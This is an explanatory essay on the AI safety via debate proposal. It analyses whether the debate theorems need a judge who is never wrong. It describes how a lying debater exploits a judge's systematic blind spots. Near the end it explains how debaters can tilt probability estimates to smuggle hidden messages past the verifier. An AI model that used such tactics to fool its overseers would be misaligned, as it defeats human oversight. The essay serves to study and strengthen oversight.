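# Which debate theorems need a judge who is always right, and which tolerate errors on average

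## What does a debate theorem promise, and where does the human judge enter it?

AI safety via debate is a proposal for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check directly. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) set out the original game in *AI safety via debate*. Two AI debaters see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. A human judge with limited time then picks a winner. Training rewards the winner, and one side's gain is the other's loss. The proposal assumes that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. If that is right, debaters with enough training should end up telling the truth, even about matters the judge could never settle alone.

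Several theorems support part of this bet. They come from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much computing a problem takes, and they show that the honest debater wins under stated conditions. They address how much can be decided with a small amount of human judgment. The reader usually has to work out from the proofs how good that judgment must be.

### A debate over a literature review

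Suppose a researcher asks an AI system, Alice, whether caffeine improves learning in college students. This question is an example from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023). The researcher will accept a yes if most of the 99 published studies both support it and have no clear methodological flaws. Alice answers yes and says that 66 studies meet this standard. Checking one study takes the researcher an hour, so checking them all would take about two and a half working weeks. A second system, Bob, has the job of finding fault with Alice's answer.

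Alice has broken one large question into 99 small ones. This is called a decomposition, and the small questions that the judge answers directly are called leaf questions. Here each leaf question is "Is this study sound, and does it support the claim?" A decomposition can have several levels, since the soundness of a study may depend on how the experimenters assigned students to groups and how many dropped out. If each question is split into q subquestions (the width) over d levels (the depth), there are q^d leaf questions. A width of ten and a depth of four give ten thousand.

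A debate puts only one or a few of these to the judge. To see how that can be enough, suppose Alice's answer is wrong and at most 49 of the studies are both sound and favourable. Then at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, without knowing which are false, he picks a false one about one time in four, and the judge exposes it by reading a single study. Over ten such debates, the chance that Alice is never caught is about 5%. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) use nearly the same arithmetic to explain their method in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*.

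A debate protocol is the set of rules for exchanging messages and deciding who wins. Protocols differ in how a leaf question reaches the judge. Bob may draw it at random, as above, or point to the study he believes Alice got wrong. In prover-estimator debate, he assigns probabilities to Alice's claims, and Alice then chooses which claim the debate continues on.

A theorem about any debate protocol has two halves, completeness and soundness. Completeness means that a debater who defends a correct answer wins, which protects Alice in the caffeine review when she is right. Soundness means that a debater who defends a wrong answer loses to an honest opponent, which protects the researcher when Alice is wrong. Both can hold with probability less than one. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras require that the verifier, meaning the judge together with the surrounding mechanical checks, accept true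 claims with probability above one half and false claims with probability below one half.

### One symbol for the judge and for the truth

In the mathematics, the human is an oracle, a black box that answers any question in a single step without showing how it reached the answer. This suits human judgment, because nobody has a program for it that a proof could analyze. The oracle is usually written O. M stands for the whole plan of work, here the instructions for the review, and M^O(x) is the answer to question x when someone carries out the plan and O makes every judgment call.

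The definitions then use O twice. The correct answer to x is defined as M^O(x), and when the debate reaches a leaf question, O answers that too. The same function therefore determines both what is true and who wins. If the judge accepts a study with botched randomisation, the theorem doesn't count this as a mistake, because any study O accepts is sound by definition. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) calls O the "human judgement oracle" and, a few lines later, the "ground-truth oracle". The 2018 proof calls the judge H, but the effect is the same because H is chosen to fit a given problem.

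So none of the three main results (the original theorem, doubly-efficient debate and prover-estimator debate) has a parameter for how often the judge is wrong. Some of their parameters limit how often a debater may fall short, and others measure how strongly a conclusion depends on the answers beneath it. Those in the second group will turn out to matter a great deal for judge error, but they are properties of the argument and would be the same under a perfect judge.

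The double use of O is harmless for some tasks, such as Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras's example of drafting a contract, where human judgment defines what counts as correct. But whether a trial botched its randomisation does not depend on anyone's judgment. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), likewise assumes that an AI system's output has a true quality, knowable in theory, which the human rater may fail to see. The 2023 paper acknowledges the difficulty at its end, where it calls human judgment "fallible in many ways" and leaves open whether its results extend to an oracle that answers some questions wrongly.

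### From the judge's answers to the true answer

Let O be the function that gives the correct answer to every leaf question, and let H be the actual judge, whose answers sometimes differ from O's. A debate theorem then yields a true answer in two steps.

In step one, the protocol delivers M^H(x), the answer that the judge's judgments imply. This is easy to show because the proofs treat the oracle as a black box, so H can replace O. The other assumptions must still hold, however. The debaters must be able to predict H, and two acceptable decompositions of the same question must not lead H to opposite conclusions. The definitions rule out such conflicts for O, but a judge with blind spots could easily produce them. The "honest" debater, whom the theorem favours, is now the one who reports what the judge would conclude, even when that conclusion is false.

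Step two is the claim that M^H(x) equals M^O(x), meaning that the plan, carried out in full with the real judge, still gives the true answer. Whether this holds depends on the plan and the judge, and no rule about who speaks when can guarantee it. Suppose 66 of the 99 caffeine studies are sound and favourable. If the judge read them all, there would still be a favourable majority after 16 wrongful rejections, but not after 17. If only 50 were sound and favourable, a single wrongful rejection would overturn the majority, even if the judge were just as careful.

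Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, divide their argument at the same place. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular use. Theirs needs one claim that the trained system reproduces the outputs of M, up to small perturbations, and another that M's outputs are mostly true. They want a mathematical proof of the first claim. The second depends partly on what human judges are like, and for it they propose trial debates in subjects such as mathematics, where the right answers are available for comparison. They expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case. UK AISI likewise treats "M(H) is safe" as an assumption separate from the theorem.

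A theorem can also include step two among its conditions. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) defines a computation as robust if its output stays the same when a small fraction of the oracle's answers change. It calls this a natural assumption because people make mistakes, and a result that a few mistakes could overturn would mean little. That seems a good reason to prefer robust plans where there is a choice, but it is not evidence that a particular plan is robust. Some important work plainly is not robust. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras cite misplaced commas in laws and contracts that cost governments and companies millions of dollars.

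The damage a judge's errors do in step two depends on their kind as well as their number. Random error is variation between repeated judgments of the same question. If a judge reads a study correctly four times in five, independently each time, the majority of eleven readings will be right about 99% of the time. Systematic error is a mistake that the judge makes every time on a given question. A judge who mistakes a valid but unfamiliar statistical method for a blunder will do so in all eleven readings, so a majority vote won't correct it. According to UK AISI, M can overcome random error with enough samples, but getting around a systematic error requires different questions.

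Using a new judge for each reading can help. Irving and colleagues suggest a majority vote among randomly chosen judges as one remedy for belief bias, the habit of rating an argument by whether its conclusion sounds right. This works when only a minority holds the misconception. If 60% of the available judges share the same misconception about the statistical method, a larger panel is more likely to reach the wrong verdict. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out during training, so they worry only about systematic ones.

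### What "worst case" and "average case" refer to

The literature calls some debate theorems worst-case and others average-case, but these labels usually describe something other than how much judge error a theorem tolerates. At least four things can vary in a debate, and a guarantee can hold for every value of one while holding only on average over another.

The labels normally describe the top-level question. Li and colleagues prove that their protocol works on each individual question, so it would work for the caffeine review. The soundness half of the 2025 theorem on prover-estimator debate holds on average over questions drawn from some distribution, so a trained debater could answer nearly all reviews correctly and still be wrong about caffeine. The paper describes this as an average-case result and lists it as a limitation.

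The distinction between worst-case and average-case also applies to the leaf questions, which are the ones put to the judge. A worst-case requirement would be that the judge correctly answers every leaf question the debaters could bring. An average-case requirement would allow the judge to be wrong on some share δ of the leaf questions in a stated distribution. The theorems use O for both the judge and the truth, so they implicitly assume the worst-case requirement, including the theorem that averages over top-level questions.

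The theorems also differ in whether a single strategy works against every opponent. In doubly-efficient debate, the honest side has a strategy that wins against any opponent, even one with unlimited computing power. Bob's strategy in the protocol of Li and colleagues also works against every possible Alice. The guarantee for prover-estimator debate is weaker. For every Alice there is a Bob who does well against her, but his strategy depends on hers.

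Finally, a single human judgment is random. When Alice in the 2023 protocol decides whether a study has a clear flaw, she states the probability that a human would find one, say three quarters. If Bob disputes her figure, the verifier asks human raters and compares the share who find a flaw with her figure. The theorem requires the share among raters to be correct, which it is by definition, but does not require any particular rater to be right.

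A guarantee that holds on average over top-level questions gives little protection against a judge's errors, as a small example shows. Suppose a theorem guarantees that the honest debater wins at least 95 of 100 debates, each about a literature review of 99 studies. In each debate, Alice, who is honest, lists a correct verdict on every study, Bob points to one study, and the judge's reading of that study decides the debate. The judge has one systematic fault and always misreads the same 1% of studies.

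An error rate of 1% can be too high even with a margin of 5%. If the misread studies are scattered independently, about 63% of the reviews contain at least one, and a Bob who has learnt the judge's weakness will point to it. He then beats an entirely truthful Alice in about 63 debates out of 100. The judge is wrong on only 1% of the studies in the literature but on 63% of those Bob brings up, because debaters induce a different distribution of questions from the natural one. Averaging over the reviews doesn't help, since most of them contain a misread study that Bob can use. To bring his expected wins down to five in a hundred, the judge could misread no more than about one study in 1,900, or one in 195,000 if each review had ten thousand leaf questions instead of 99.

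## Why does the original PSPACE argument need a judge who is right every time?

In the caffeine review, Bob moved only once, pointing to a study that the judge then read. Irving and colleagues' theorem covers debates in which the two sides answer each other many times. Its proof depends on what the judge would decide at the end of every possible line of argument, including the many that the debaters never follow.

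The theorem is about PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The class sets no limit on time, so a computation may run for exponentially many steps as long as it reuses the same memory. Examples include playing Go perfectly with a limit on the number of turns and counting the primes below a very large number.

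Under the theorem, any problem in this class has a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a debate with polynomially many steps gives the right answer. "Polynomial-time" means that the judge's workload also grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Optimal play means that neither debater could do better by arguing differently. The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power to find optimal play, an assumption that later theorems drop. Drucker's *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates* credits the link between debates and PSPACE to a 1976 paper by Chandra and Stockmeyer. The new idea in the 2018 safety proposal was to use a human judge and train AI systems on the verdicts.

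### Moves and quantifiers

A judge H working alone can settle a question q only if it is easy to answer directly, which puts it in the class P. If Alice may offer one piece of evidence x, the answer is yes when there exists an x that the judge accepts, written ∃x H(q, x). This gives the class NP, whose problems may be hard to solve but have solutions that are easy to check, like a sudoku. If Bob may then reply with y, Alice needs an x that the judge accepts whatever Bob replies, written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), where ∀ means "for all".

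Each additional statement adds a quantifier. Alice's statements add ∃, because she needs only one good move, and Bob's add ∀, because her case has to withstand anything he says. Once the number of statements can grow with the length of the question, these formulas cover all of PSPACE. The proof in the 2018 paper uses the textbook result that every PSPACE problem has a formula of this form, together with the fact that a debate judged by H determines whether the formula is true.

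The textbook fact rests on a halving trick. *Lecture 29*, from a University of Washington course, presents it as a game about paths. Suppose Alice claims that a computation of about a million steps ends in "yes". She states what the computer's memory contains at the halfway point, and Bob picks the half he doubts. They repeat this on the half he picked, and after 20 rounds a single step remains, which the judge checks against the program's rules. If the computation does not end in "yes", at least one half of Alice's claim is false whatever she says the memory contains at the halfway point, so Bob can always pick a false half.

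### One wrong verdict in a three-move game

Barbosa (2018), in *Other PSPACE-complete problems*, gives a formula small enough to play out in full:

∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ [(x₁ or x₂) and (x₂ or x₃) and (not x₂ or not x₃)]

Each variable is 0 (false) or 1 (true). Alice says the formula is true. She sets x₁, then Bob sets x₂, then Alice sets x₃. The judge then works out the part in square brackets, and Alice wins if it is true. The last two conditions in the brackets together mean that x₂ and x₃ must differ.

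| x₁ (Alice) | x₂ (Bob) | x₃ (Alice) | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Bob wins |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | Bob wins |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Alice wins |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | Bob wins |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Bob wins |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Alice wins |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Alice wins |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Bob wins |

Alice should open with 1, which satisfies the first condition. She then plays the opposite of Bob's move and wins whether he plays 0 or 1, so the formula is true. If she opened with 0, Bob would also play 0 and the first condition would fail.

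Suppose the judge makes one mistake and rejects the final position 1, 0, 1, which Alice should win. Both of her possible answers after the moves 1 and 0 now lose. Bob therefore has a winning reply to her opening of 1, and he already had one to her opening of 0. He wins the game, so the result of the debate is that a true formula is false. This happens even though both players play perfectly and the judge would judge the other seven final positions correctly.

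Some mistakes would have done no harm. Rejecting 0, 1, 0 changes nothing, because Alice has no need to go there, and wrongly accepting a position could only help her. The judge only needs to be right at 1, 0, 1 and 1, 1, 0, where her winning strategy ends. A strategy for Alice fixes one move at each of her turns but must allow for every move Bob could make, so the number of positions where it can end doubles with each yes-or-no choice he makes. After twenty such choices there are more than a million, and if Alice has no other winning strategy, the judge has to be right at all of them.

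A wrong verdict can also make a false claim win. Barbosa gives a second formula in which the last condition is (x₂ or not x₃). Bob wins by playing 0, since no value of x₃ then satisfies both of the last two conditions. Four final positions have x₂ = 0, and a correct judge awards all four to Bob. If the judge wrongly accepts even one of them, Alice can win. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts 1, 0, 1. Alice opens with 1. If Bob plays 0, she answers 1 and the judge accepts. If he plays 1, the bracket is true whatever she plays next.

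### Why a low average error does not help

In a debate about counting primes that Irving and colleagues describe, a judge's mistake about one number can make a wrong count win. Alice states how many primes there are in a range and in each half of it. Bob names the half where he thinks her count is wrong, and they continue until a single number is left for the judge to test. Suppose the judge's only mistake is to believe that 91, which is 7 times 13, is prime. If Alice correctly says that there are 25 primes below 100, Bob can keep choosing the half that contains 91 until she has to say that 91 is not prime, and the judge rules against her. If she says 26 and counts 91 as the extra prime, Bob cannot beat her. A single mistake has the same effect in a debate about the primes below a billion, where the judge is wrong about only one number in a billion.

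An exact count leaves no margin for error, but letting a debater choose the final position also causes trouble, as the choice of studies did in the literature reviews. Suppose Bob's last move lets him pick any of 50 final positions that a correct judge would award to an honest Alice. If the actual judge is wrong on 1% of positions, independently of one another, and Bob knows which ones, he can win with probability 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%.

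The judge must be right every time because of the ∀ in front of Bob's move. "For all y, the judge accepts" covers all 50 positions, so one exception makes it false, however good the judge's average. When Alice is the dishonest one, her ∃ also becomes a ∀, because "no move of hers works" means that the judge rejects every move. In both cases, the ∀ covers the dishonest debater's moves. Twenty yes-or-no choices lead to about a million endings, so keeping the dishonest side's chance of winning at 5% would allow only about one wrong verdict in 20 million.

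This arithmetic assumes that the judge makes systematic errors that Bob can find. If the judge instead errs at random, 1% of the time at every position, Bob can't make an error more likely by steering the debate, and an honest Alice wins 99% of the time.

It also assumes that Alice has only one good answer to each of Bob's moves. If she has two, and the judge's errors on them are independent, Bob needs a move after which the judge is wrong about both. His chance of finding one among 50 moves falls to about 0.5%. But the theorem covers every problem in PSPACE, including formulas like Barbosa's where only one answer wins, so its proof can't assume a second good answer. The errors also may not be independent, since a judge with a mistaken belief about statistics may well reject both answers for the same reason.

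Programs that play board games face a similar problem, because they search ahead through positions whose values they can only estimate. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), repeatedly picking the best estimate tends to enlarge the errors, though in practice this rarely makes deeper search worse. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) summarises an explanation by Nau and colleagues, in which the effect is strongest when players have many moves to choose from, neighbouring positions differ a lot in value, and the estimates take few distinct values. Debate seems to meet the first and third conditions, because a debater can say almost anything and a verdict has only two values. Whether it meets the second depends on whether similar arguments deserve similar verdicts, which will vary with the subject. The good record of chess programs is therefore weak evidence that debate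 would escape the problem.

### What the 2018 authors say about fallible judges

In their list of future work, Irving and colleagues write that their theory models judges as "limited but free of error", and they ask for richer models. They say that whether people are good enough judges is an empirical question. They think an honest "I don't know" at the end of a debate would be fine, but successful lies could be disastrous.

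*AI Safety via Debate* (2018) is more hopeful in its discussion of belief bias. It says the PSPACE argument indicates that there is some threshold of judge performance above which the debaters' capacity is practically the only limit, and that the question is whether people are above it. This seems to read too much into the theorem, which shows that a judge who never errs is good enough, but not that any lower standard would do. In Barbosa's games, one error in eight is already too many. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), a later call for experiments with human judges, describes the threshold as "only intuition". The threshold could differ so much between questions that even strong judges would fall short on many of them.

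One of the remedies proposed in 2018 would narrow the requirement. If people judge some questions better than others, it may be enough to know which ones they cannot judge with confidence. The judge would then have to be right every time only on the remaining questions. Someone would still have to work out which questions to exclude, and debaters would have a reason to look for remaining questions that the judge gets wrong.

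The 2018 paper also contains a small experiment with a judge who is often wrong. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Two AI players saw the whole image. One named the correct digit and the other a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge. When the six pixels were chosen at random, the classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time. In the debates, the honest player won on 88.9% of images, even though a win required beating all nine possible wrong digits. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%.

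A judge who errs on 40% of random cases can be wrong in only 11% of debates, because the honest player also chooses what the judge sees. The error rate on a natural distribution can therefore overstate the danger as well as understate it. The result also depends on how much freedom the liar has. When the liar did not have to name a digit in advance, and any wrong guess by the classifier counted as a win for the liar, the honest player's win rate with six pixels dropped to 74.4%.

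On random pixels, the classifier's mistakes were spread over many pairs of digits, but the lies that succeeded in debate were concentrated on claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues think this was probably because the rules let players reveal only the white pixels that make up a digit, so an honest player could not show a dark spot where an 8 would have been white. The liars found this systematic error by searching for winning moves with full access to the classifier.

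### Does it help if the judge reads less?

If every judgment can go wrong, asking for fewer of them seems a natural remedy. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) works out how few are needed. It measures this by debate query complexity, the smallest number of bits that a verifier must read, from the question and the debate together, to reach the correct decision when both debaters have unlimited computing power. The paper proves that this number grows only with the logarithm of the question's length n for exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly. PSPACE/poly is PSPACE with a limited amount of extra information supplied for each question length, so it includes everything that the 2018 theorem covers.

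The method, cross-examination, treats the judge's procedure in the original debate as a circuit of m logic gates, each of which computes one bit from two others. After the debate, Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob points to one gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The verifier reads Bob's pointer, which takes log₂ m bits, and then Alice's values for that gate and its two inputs, which take three more. The exact bound is therefore log₂ m + 3 bits, or 23 bits for a circuit of a million gates.

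Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the verifier needs around 20 queries for a million-bit question, however complex the problem. That seems a little low, because the circuit may be much larger than the question. If its size grew with the cube of the question's length, the bound would be 63 bits, which is still very few. They also show that the number of queries can't be reduced much further. If the answer depends on all n bits of the question, the verifier must read at least log₂ n bits, or log₂ n − 3 if it chooses its queries at random and errs up to a third of the time.

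Reading fewer bits does make random errors less likely. A judge who misreads each bit with probability 1% will make at least one error in about 21% of debates when reading 23 bits, and in practically every debate when reading a million.

The requirement hardly changes for systematic errors, because Bob chooses which gate the judge inspects. The judge checks only one gate out of a million, but it could be any of them. If the judge would reject a correct value at some gate, Bob can point to that gate and beat an honest Alice. If the judge would accept a wrong value at a gate that affects the answer, a dishonest Alice can put her one false value there and compute all the later gates correctly from it, which leaves Bob with no error that the judge would recognise.

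The paper's own lower bound rests on a closely related fact. A verifier that reads 20 bits, choosing each one based on what it has already read, can reach any of about a million positions. If the answer depends on every bit of the question, the verifier must be able to reach every bit. For each bit, there are also two questions that differ only in that bit and have opposite answers, so a judge who always misreads it will get both wrong. Deciding whether a string contains an odd number of ones is even more sensitive to errors, because misreading any single bit gives the wrong answer for every string.

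Cross-examination makes each check much easier. A person or a computer can compare a logic gate with its table of four possible inputs almost without error, so for a purely mechanical computation a judge may realistically be right a million times out of a million. The question of whether a study is sound does not break down into logic gates this way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume a verifier that computes a known function correctly, and they list questions that call for human values among their open problems. Showing judges less of the debate may have a drawback, however. Irving and colleagues warned in 2018 that judges who see only a few statements at a time may be more prone to error.

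If chance determined what the judge inspects, the debaters could no longer choose it. *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions* (Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 1995) showed that a verifier can decide any PSPACE problem by reading a constant number of bits of a debate. A true claim always passes if its defender plays well, and a false one passes at most half the time, a rate that repeated checks reduce. Only the question and the verifier's coin tosses determine which bits it reads. So if it has a 2% chance of landing on a bit that it misreads, misreading adds at most two percentage points to its error rate, whatever the debaters write.

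This does count as tolerance for errors on average, but only for errors in reading bits. In the construction of Condon and colleagues, the debaters write their statements in a special code, and one of them adds a coded proof that the original verifier would have accepted. Writing that proof requires the verifier's program, and nobody has such a program for a person deciding whether a trial botched its randomisation.

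## Which judge errors does doubly-efficient debate tolerate?

The coded debates of Condon and colleagues need a judge whose procedure someone can write as a program. Doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2023, treats human judgment as a black box. It is called doubly efficient because the honest debater needs little more computation than it takes to solve the problem, and the number of human judgments the verifier needs does not grow with the length of the argument.

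*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a blog post about this work, describes the aim as creating the same training incentives as unlimited human judgment would. So the method can at best do as well as the judge would with unlimited time.

### One disputed step

In the simplest protocol, the researcher gives both debaters a plan in plain language, such as the instructions for the caffeine review. The debate then has three steps:

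1. Alice carries out the plan and writes a full transcript. It contains every intermediate result and, for each judgment call, the answer she predicts a human would give.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong, and to the earlier entries on which it depends.
3. The verifier reads only those entries and checks the step, asking a human at most one question. Alice wins if the step is right, and Bob wins if it is wrong.

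According to Theorem 5.3 of the 2023 paper, the honest side always wins this game. For a plan of T steps, each honest debater does work proportional to T log T.

The verifier can skip the rest of the transcript because the paper allows cross-examination, which Barnes, Christiano and colleagues introduced in *Writeup*, an account of research at OpenAI in late 2019. It lets the debaters and the verifier question fresh copies of either debater, and the copies cannot communicate. With a language model, a fresh copy is the same model without the earlier messages. A copy that doesn't know which step Bob has attacked can't adjust its answer to the attack, so a debater who invents answers along the way risks contradicting herself. Cross-examination doesn't protect against a mistaken judge, because if Alice knows that the judge believes a falsehood, all her copies can assert it consistently.

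Theorem 5.1 replaces cross-examination with the halving trick from the PSPACE proof. The verifier has to read each of Alice's midpoint descriptions in full, so its work grows with the plan's memory use. Bob can still reach any step by choosing which half to follow, so the two theorems require the same of the judge.

### Which answers must be right

Both theorems assume that the judge gives one fixed answer to each question. As in the literature reviews, a truthful Alice is safe only if the judge would agree with every one of her answers. If a plan puts 1,000 questions to a judge who has an independent 1% chance of being wrong on each, her transcript contains ten misjudged steps on average. The chance that it contains none is 0.99^1000, or about 4 in 100,000. For a truthful Alice to have a 95% chance of being safe, the judge could be wrong on only about one question in 20,000.

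Alice can also try to win by reporting what the judge would say at the ten misjudged steps and continuing from there. Bob then cannot point to any step the judge would reject, so the correct answer wins if the ten false entries leave the plan's conclusion unchanged. But neither theorem guarantees that they will, and training that rewards Alice for winning this way also rewards her for repeating the judge's mistakes.

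When Alice defends a wrong answer, her transcript contains at least one false step. The proof lets Bob point to any false step, so the judge would have to recognise one wherever Alice put it, even in answer to a question that would never appear in a truthful transcript. If Bob instead always points to the first false step, every step before it is true, so the same question appears in the truthful transcript. The judge then only has to be right about the questions in the truthful transcript.

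This helps much less when Alice also chooses the plan. The 2023 paper extends its protocols to cases where she proposes a solution and an argument for it, and the debate is about whether the argument is correct. Each false argument raises its own questions, and a dishonest Alice will look for one whose flaw the judge cannot see. If she can produce a million arguments with one fatal flaw each, and the judge would recognise 99.99% of the flaws, the judge would still miss the flaws in 100 arguments.

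The blog post gives a real example of a flaw that readers missed. Robert Moses, who held no elected office, drafted New York State laws in which a few key phrases gave him enormous power, and the legislators who voted for them did not know how much. An opponent with the same legal knowledge could have pointed to those phrases. That would have been enough only if the legislators could understand a phrase when they read it on its own, and no theorem shows that they could.

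A judge's mistake during training can also affect what happens after training. In the setup that Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe, humans take no part once training is over, and users trust Alice's output unless Bob objects. If Bob has learnt that the judge never upholds a certain objection, he has no reason to raise it.

### Probabilities in place of verdicts

People often disagree about whether a study has a clear flaw, so Theorem 6.2 lets the oracle give a random answer. In the 2024 conference version of the paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest thinking of it as picking a person at random and asking for that person's judgment. The debate goes through the plan one step at a time:

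1. Alice states a probability for the next entry in the transcript, for example 75% that a human would find a clear flaw in this study.
2. The debaters draw a random number between 0 and 1. Each side contributes a number through cross-examination, and the draw is the fractional part of the sum, which is uniformly random if either contribution is. The entry is a yes if the draw is no higher than Alice's probability.
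3. Bob either accepts Alice's probability or objects to it.
4. If he objects, the verifier collects r human answers to the question. Alice loses if the share of yeses differs from her figure by 1/(4d) or more, and otherwise she wins.
5. If Bob never objects, the last entry in the transcript is the result.

The proof sets d to 150K, rounded up, and r to 192 d² ln 100, where K measures how strongly the plan's result depends on the judge's answers. When K is 1, d is 150, so Alice's figure must match the raters' to within a sixth of a percentage point, and the verifier needs about 20 million answers to settle one objection. With Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds sampling error more tightly than the proof does, the verifier needs 3.3 million.

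The exact constants matter little. *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result* (Irving, 2023) announced a version of the proof that the proof-checking program Lean has verified. Its constants are different, and the 2023 paper advises unsure readers to trust the Lean version's constants. The number of answers grows with K² and does not depend on the length of the plan. With the paper's constants, a debate saves human effort only if carrying out the plan in full would take more than about 20 million × K² judgments.

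Under the theorem, Alice wins with probability at least 3/5 when her claim is true and at most 2/5 when it is false. Asked about these figures, Irving replied that all that matters is that the honest side's chance of winning exceeds one half. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result can then bring that chance as close to 1 as desired.

### What averaging removes

With 20 million independent answers, an individual rater's slip or odd opinion has almost no effect on whether Alice passes the check.

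Independent answers are hard to get. If each of 1,000 raters always answers a given question the same way, asking them repeatedly still gives the verifier a sample of only 1,000 people. Suppose three quarters of all qualified readers would find a flaw in a study. The share in a random pool of 1,000 will typically be off by about 1.4 percentage points, which is eight times what the protocol allows when K is 1. If Alice correctly predicts the share among all qualified readers, she would then lose disputes that she ought to win.

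Averaging also doesn't correct a frequent mistake. Suppose a trial botched its randomisation, and each rater has a one-in-five chance of missing this. The share of raters who notice will settle at 80%, and Alice passes the check by stating 80%. The debaters then draw the entry at random with those odds, so the transcript has the wrong entry one time in five. More raters would make the 80% estimate more precise but wouldn't move it closer to 100%. To remove the error, the plan itself has to ask for several readings and go by the majority.

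The judge error that matters for the theorem is therefore the bias on each question, which is the gap between the actual judge's probability of saying yes and the correct probability. In the example, this bias is 20 percentage points, even though each rater errs at random.

### How much bias the proof can absorb

Theorem 6.2 applies to K-Lipschitz plans. A plan M is K-Lipschitz at the oracle O if, for every other oracle O′ and every question x that someone might ask,

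|P[M^O′(x) = 1] − P[M^O(x) = 1]| < K × max over z of |P[O′(z) = 1] − P[O(z) = 1]|.

The left side is the change in the plan's result when O′ replaces O. The maximum on the right is the largest change in answer probability for any leaf question z. If every answer probability changes by at most one percentage point, the plan's result changes by less than K percentage points.

The paper needs this condition because honest debaters also make small errors when they predict human answers. In a plan of T steps, errors of about 1/T at each step can add up to a large change at the end. The 2024 version illustrates this with a yes-or-no survey, where small errors in people's answers barely affect the average. But if the researcher wants to know whether the number of yeses is odd, one wrong answer reverses the result.

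The same condition limits how much a biased judge can change the result. The paper does not calculate how much bias its theorem tolerates, but this can be worked out from the last lines of the proof. Let β be the largest bias of the actual judge H on any leaf question, and suppose the debaters predict H's answers. The proof shows that the debate then gives nearly the same result as running the plan with an oracle that differs from H by less than 1/d on every question. This oracle differs from O by less than 1/d + β, so the plan's result differs from the correct one by less than K/d + Kβ, where K/d is at most 1/150.

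If Alice's claim is false, the plan says yes with probability below 1/3 when it runs with correct answers. The proof adds 1/25 and 1/50 for unlucky samples. Her chance of winning is therefore at most

1/3 + 1/150 + 1/25 + 1/50 + Kβ = 2/5 + Kβ,

which is below one half if Kβ is below 0.1. If her claim is true, she wins with probability at least

(49/50)² × (2/3 − 1/150 − Kβ),

which is above one half if Kβ is below about 0.139. The stricter of the two conditions decides, so the right side stays ahead as long as the judge's bias is below 0.1/K on every question.

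The threshold is one half because repeating the debate and taking the majority result makes the likelier winner even more likely to win. A liar who wins 45% of debates has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning most of 1,001 debates. If bias raises her chance above one half, repetition makes her more likely to win overall.

The bias that 0.1/K allows depends on the plan. The table gives approximate values for five plans a researcher might use on 99 studies, each of which either counts in favour of caffeine or does not.

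| Plan | K | Bias allowed on every question | Answers needed to settle an objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick one study at random and report whether it counts | 1 | 10 points | 20 million |
| Take the majority, given that at least 66 or at most 33 count | 2.8 | 3.6 points | 160 million |
| Check that ten chosen studies all count | 10 | 1 point | 2 billion |
| Take the majority, however close | 50 | 0.2 points | 50 billion |
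| Find out whether the number that count is odd | 99 | 0.1 points | 200 billion |

Reading 99 studies would take far less work than any of these debates, but the table's third column shows that the same judge can be good enough for one plan and a hundred times too biased for another. The two majority plans also show that K depends on which cases can arise. The Lean proof defines K for a single question x, according to *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the description that accompanies it. A clear-cut review can therefore have a small K even if the same plan would have a large K in a close one. A plan in plain language has no formula for K, so K would have to be estimated by experiment.

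Leaving more margin for the judge's bias requires more human answers. If d were 10K instead of 150K, settling an objection would take about 88,000 answers when K is 1, instead of 20 million. But the looser check would use up 0.1 of the margin by itself and leave less than 0.007/K for the judge's bias.

In the proof, the honest debater also has to estimate each probability to within 1/(8d), which is a twelfth of a percentage point when K is 1. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that this may overestimate what AI systems can do, and ask whether approximate predictions could be enough.

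### Debaters who tilt their figures

The protocol must tolerate small errors in Alice's probabilities, so she can shift them slightly on purpose. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) prove that, under the same protocol and constants, a debater can shift every probability by up to 1/(16d) and still win about as often against an honest opponent. When K is 1, this limit is a twenty-fourth of a percentage point.

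The direction of the shift can carry a message. In the paper's example debate about whether a bridge is unsafe, Alice selects evidence that subtly suggests neglected maintenance as the cause. The information leaked this way grows with the number of steps times the square of the shift. With a shift of 1/(16d) and K = 1, revealing much of one yes-or-no secret would take millions of steps.

As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let Bob object to either a single figure or a persistent drift over the last W steps. This catches a steady shift of 1/(d√W), so a window of 256 steps would catch a shift of 1/(16d). The verifier would have to collect answers for every step in the window, about 11 billion when K is 1.

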